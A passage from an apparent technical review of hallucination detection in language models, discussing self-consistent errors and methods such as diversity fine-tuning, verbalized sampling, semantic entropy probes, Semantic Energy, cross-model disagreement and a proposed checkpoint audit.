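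Two other studies reach similar conclusions by measuring consistency across different prompts instead of repeated samples of one prompt. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that detection methods detect consistency and not correctness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) finds that models which apply medical concepts more consistently across related prompts are more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after accounting for their medical knowledge. Within a single model, though, consistency on a particular concept doesn't predict whether the model will make a mistake about that concept. Neither study gives a rate of self-consistent errors, because a model can change its answer when the prompt changes and still repeat the same answer in every sample of one prompt.

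None of these 2026 studies counts self-consistent errors, as Tan and colleagues define them, in either reasoning or commercial models. Althoubi has released all 74,944 graded answers, so anyone could at least count the questions on which all eight samples give the same wrong answer, with reasoning on and off.

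## Experiments on restoring or replacing the disagreement signal

When a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled, developers can try to make its wrong answers vary again or look for a sign of error that doesn't depend on variation. Researchers have tried both, but few have tested their methods separately on self-consistent errors.

### Fine-tuning a model to vary its answers

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia passages, and collected ten responses to each question. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten responses were identical, so semantic entropy could not flag them. They then fine-tuned this model and two others, from the Mistral and Qwen families, to give more varied answers.

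The supervised version has three steps:

1. A language model paraphrases the reference answer to a question up to nine times. It sees its earlier paraphrases each time, and the temperature rises from 0.7 to 1.1 to encourage new wording.
2. A language model checks that all the paraphrases mean the same thing. If they don't, the whole set is discarded.
3. Fine-tuning treats every remaining paraphrase as an equally good answer.

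The DPO version trains on lists of answers. The preferred list contains varied paraphrases of the right answer, and the rejected list contains near-copies.

Neither version trains the model on wrong answers. The idea is that a model in the habit of rewording its answers will keep the same meaning when it knows the fact, but give a different guess when it doesn't. Li and colleagues tested this by grading one answer sampled at temperature 0.05 and computing semantic entropy from nine more sampled at 0.8. The table averages their results over the three models. The AUROC column also averages over TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, which contains real Google queries.

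| Model version | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy on the other two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.712 | 64.8% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 | 55.2% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning on varied answers | 0.749 | 58.5% | 28.6% |
| DPO on varied answers | 0.746 | 65.8% | 28.7% |
| Both | 0.761 | 58.4% | 28.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning alone produced about half of the largest gain. Fine-tuning on varied answers lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 4 to 9 points, depending on the model, while DPO alone produced about two thirds of the largest gain with no average loss of accuracy. The ranking of the versions is uncertain. Every accuracy figure in the paper is consistent with a test of 400 questions, and at that size a single AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.025.

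The lost accuracy also makes the AUROC gains harder to interpret. If fine-tuning makes a model wrong on questions it used to get right, its new errors may well vary from sample to sample. Such errors are easy to detect, so they raise the AUROC even if the check still misses every error it missed before.

### Real uncertainty or added noise

Right answers also became less stable. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning on varied answers raised semantic entropy overall, though more for hallucinations. With the detection threshold set so that 80% of right answers pass, the check missed 33.7% of hallucinations on NQ-Open before this fine-tuning and 19.0% after it. On SQuAD, the share missed fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. But a threshold set this way rises when right answers vary more, which hides the extra variation. Keeping the old threshold would cause more false alarms.

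In one of their examples, the question was which substance yields oxygen and hydrogen by electrolysis. The original model answered "Water" nine times. The fine-tuned model's answers included "Water solution", "Water molecules" and "Water electrolyzed", and its low-temperature answer was "Water electrolyte pair". A strict test of mutual implication could put these answers in different groups, and "Water electrolyte pair" is a worse answer for the reader than "Water".

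Another example is the question of what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The correct answer is white, but the original model answered orange all nine times. After fine-tuning, its answers included deep blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold, so the check now flags the question. If the training had exposed uncertainty already present in the model, orange should still be common and plain white might appear, but neither happened. The new colours seem closer to noise than to recovered uncertainty. Such noise can still help detection if it affects wrong answers more than right ones.

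Li and colleagues ran two tests that help separate these possibilities. First, they sampled the original models at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 to see whether more randomness would work as well as fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned version had a higher AUROC in all 18 comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.164. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than add randomness, although choosing the best version for each comparison favours the fine-tuned models.

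Second, they used the fine-tuned models' semantic entropy to predict the original models' errors. If fine-tuning had exposed existing uncertainty, this should work better than using the original models' own semantic entropy. The average AUROC was 0.692, slightly below the 0.712 obtained with the original models' entropy. It was higher on all three question sets for Qwen, lower on all three for Llama, and mixed for Mistral. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal transfers effectively, but only the Qwen results support the idea that fine-tuning exposed uncertainty that the original samples did not show.

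They don't report how many errors were still identical across all samples after fine-tuning. Later training with a majority-vote reward could also undo the effect by pushing the varied guesses back towards one answer.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, try to recover variety with a prompt instead of more training. They argue that preference tuning narrows a model's answers partly because raters prefer familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had marked as equally correct. The response that a base model found more probable tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. Their model of the reward is

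r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is the real usefulness of a response, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and α measures the raters' bias towards typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Under the KL-penalised objective, this bias raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β before they are multiplied by the usual reward factor.

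Raters who can't look up when the railway closed may therefore not choose at random. If 1952 is twice as probable as any other year and α is 0.57, they would prefer it to another year about 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, tuning would raise its share from 0.40 to 0.97. The calculation is rough because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token averages over whole responses, but it shows how raters' shared preference for the familiar could lead a model to give the same guess almost every time.

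Verbalized sampling prompts a model for several responses at once, such as five, with a probability for each. If a tuned model tends to give its single most likely reply, it will answer "tell me a joke" with a stock joke, but a request for five jokes with probabilities will produce a varied list. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states in this way, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities were close to the frequencies of state names in a pretraining corpus. Repeatedly asking for one state mostly produced a few, such as California and Texas. In creative writing, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

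The experiments included creative writing, simulated dialogue and questions with many valid answers, but not error detection, so the method was not tested on self-consistent errors. To use it as a check, someone could ask the model for five possible closing years, with a probability for each, and treat a low probability for the top one as a warning. The check would depend entirely on the stated probabilities, because the model has to give five years even when it has learned the correct date.

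Verbalized sampling also aims to recover the base model's distribution. That could expose a guess that the model's samples agree on only because of preference tuning. It would not help with a misconception that the base model already repeated from its training text. Further tuning might also change the probabilities that the model states.

Other work on prompting gives mixed results:

- *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports part of the idea, since a description could then contain information that repeated samples lack.
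- *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better than a plain request to list all the answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.
- *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that changing the prompt's wording did not reliably remove bias from simulated coin flips. Its remedy, rejection sampling, keeps only some of the model's draws so that they match a target distribution. This works for a coin, but nobody knows the right target distribution for a factual question.

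*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some of a model's tuned layers with the corresponding layers of the pretrained model. This recovered variety in answers to open-ended questions while keeping precision high, and it worked better than restoring the same number of the earliest or latest layers. The method needs the pretrained weights. The published comparison covers questions with several right answers, so it doesn't show whether repeated wrong answers to a question with one right answer would start to vary.

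### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Other methods look for uncertainty inside the model. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a question has high or low semantic entropy, to avoid drawing ten samples for every question. They drew samples only to label a set of training questions, and didn't need to grade any answers.

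The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, and did nearly as well on activations from before the model started its answer. To test whether they tracked uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probes' estimates fell too.

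These probes detected hallucinations in short answers to unfamiliar kinds of questions better than probes trained on graded answers did, with AUROC 0.077 to 0.105 higher across three models. They performed worse than semantic entropy computed from actual samples.

A semantic entropy probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, so it tends to miss the same errors. When a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the training label is "low entropy", and the probe learns to score the question as low risk. Kossen and colleagues don't report separate results for such self-consistent errors in their main comparisons. Probes trained on graded answers look more promising for these errors, since they still scored well above chance on them in tests by Tan and colleagues.

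If training makes more wrong answers unanimous, a semantic entropy probe trained afterward will learn to predict the new, lower entropies. A probe trained on an earlier checkpoint would have learned from the earlier, higher entropies, but training also changes the activations it reads, so whether it would still work is an open question.

### Semantic Energy

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use the overall level of a model's token scores, which softmax discards. Two candidate tokens with scores of 12 and 10 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with scores of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that higher scores indicate more training on a topic, so the level of the scores can reveal uncertainty that the probabilities don't show.

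They sample several answers and group them by meaning, as for semantic entropy. If all the samples fall into one group, the energy is the average of −z over all their tokens, where z is the model's score for each token. Higher energy means more uncertainty.

Their most useful test covers only questions on which all the samples agreed, so every wrong answer in it is repeated across the samples. The table's precision figures for semantic entropy also give the error rate among these answers. Semantic entropy is the same for all these questions, so its precision equals the share of right answers.

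| Model | Question set | Error rate among consistent answers | AUROC of Semantic Energy on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 |

Semantic entropy scores exactly 0.5 on these questions, so the method does add information, but the signal is weak, about as strong as the one Liu found in token entropy.

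Training could erode this signal without changing the model's answers. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores behave like energies only because of how developers initialise and regularise models. Reinforcement learning also acts on the scores through the probabilities. A score level that indicated doubt at one checkpoint might therefore mean something else at the next, and Ma and colleagues' experiments don't compare checkpoints.

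### Comparing with a second model

When a model gives the same answer in every sample, other models' answers can still differ from it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost et al., 2026) compares how similar a model's answers are to one another with how similar they are to answers from other models. Suppose all eight of a model's samples give 1952 as the year a railway closed, while two other models give 1954 and 1949. The first model's answers match one another but not the other models' answers, so the gap between the two similarities is large and the method flags the question.

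The test used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own samples agreed, its wrong answers disagreed with the other models more than its right answers did. Adding the gap to the ordinary consistency score also improved the choice of which questions to leave unanswered.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes running the answer through a second model and measuring how improbable the text is under that model. This needs no extra samples and, unlike Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe, no graded answers. It is also meant to catch confident errors, which the first model's own uncertainty can't reveal.

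These checks fail when both models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that this is common. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, against 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

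More accurate models shared more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a link between them.

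Even so, a second model can catch many errors. Suppose it is right on half the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the rest. It repeats 30% of the first model's errors and disagrees with the other 70%. If the 60% rises to 74%, it still disagrees with 63% of the errors. Open questions leave more room for different mistakes than multiple choice, which may be partly why Tan and colleagues found smaller overlaps.

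Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The models must therefore have disagreed on most of the questions that the majority got wrong. A check that flags every disagreement would also flag questions on which only one weak model was wrong.

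Training can weaken this signal too. A model trained on text written by its verifier will probably pick up some of the verifier's errors, and rewarding agreement with a second model directly discourages the disagreement that the signal depends on.

### Auditing each checkpoint

Since training could weaken any of these signals, developers need to measure them during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking the entropy of responses, the variety of their word sequences and the spread of rewards, and treats a simultaneous fall in all three as a sign of collapse. These measurements don't require known answers and would probably catch a model that answers 0 to everything. But entropy also falls when a model learns the right answers, so developers need labelled questions to tell whether the model is learning or repeating the same errors.

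An audit could work as follows:

1. Before training, set aside several thousand short questions with known answers, and never use them for training or rewards.
2. Fix the prompt, temperature, number of samples, length limit, grading method and method of grouping answers.
3. At each checkpoint, generate one answer at temperature 0 and fifteen samples per question.
4. Classify each question by whether the main answer is right and whether all the samples agree with it. Count refusals separately, since a model that refuses more often will seem to make fewer errors of every kind.
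5. Report the number of self-consistent errors and the error rate among consistent answers beside accuracy.
6. Keep the results for each question, to find out whether new self-consistent errors replaced right answers or varied guesses.
7. If the product will use a fallback detector, such as a probe or a second model, measure its AUROC on the consistent answers alone.

The sampling settings have to stay fixed because a lower temperature alone would increase the number of self-consistent errors. Grading against reference answers is safer than grading with a second model, because a judge model that shares an error will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

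Some questions will change category by chance. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95, all fifteen samples will repeat it 46% of the time, so two audits of the same checkpoint would classify that question differently about half the time. Running the audit twice on the starting model shows how much change to expect from chance. A developer who uses the audit to choose between checkpoints also needs a second set of questions for the final report, because the choice favours checkpoints that did well on the first set by luck.

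AUROC can't replace these counts. For a check that flags any disagreement,

AUROC = 0.5 + (w − f) / 2

where w is the share of wrong answers whose samples vary and f is the share of right answers whose samples vary. It depends on these two shares but not on how many errors there are. Two invented training runs from the same starting model show the problem:

| 1,000 questions | Starting model | After run A | After run B |
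|---|---|---|---|
| Right and consistent | 400 | 665 | 600 |
| Right, but samples vary | 300 | 35 | 300 |
| Wrong and consistent | 60 | 120 | 40 |
| Wrong, and samples vary | 240 | 180 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Error rate among consistent answers | 13.0% | 15.3% | 6.3% |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Run A doubles the number of self-consistent errors and leaves accuracy unchanged, but its AUROC rises because correct answers now rarely vary. Run B reduces both self-consistent and inconsistent errors and makes consistent answers more reliable, but its AUROC falls because the self-consistency check could already catch most of the errors it removes. A developer who compared only AUROCs would therefore choose run A.
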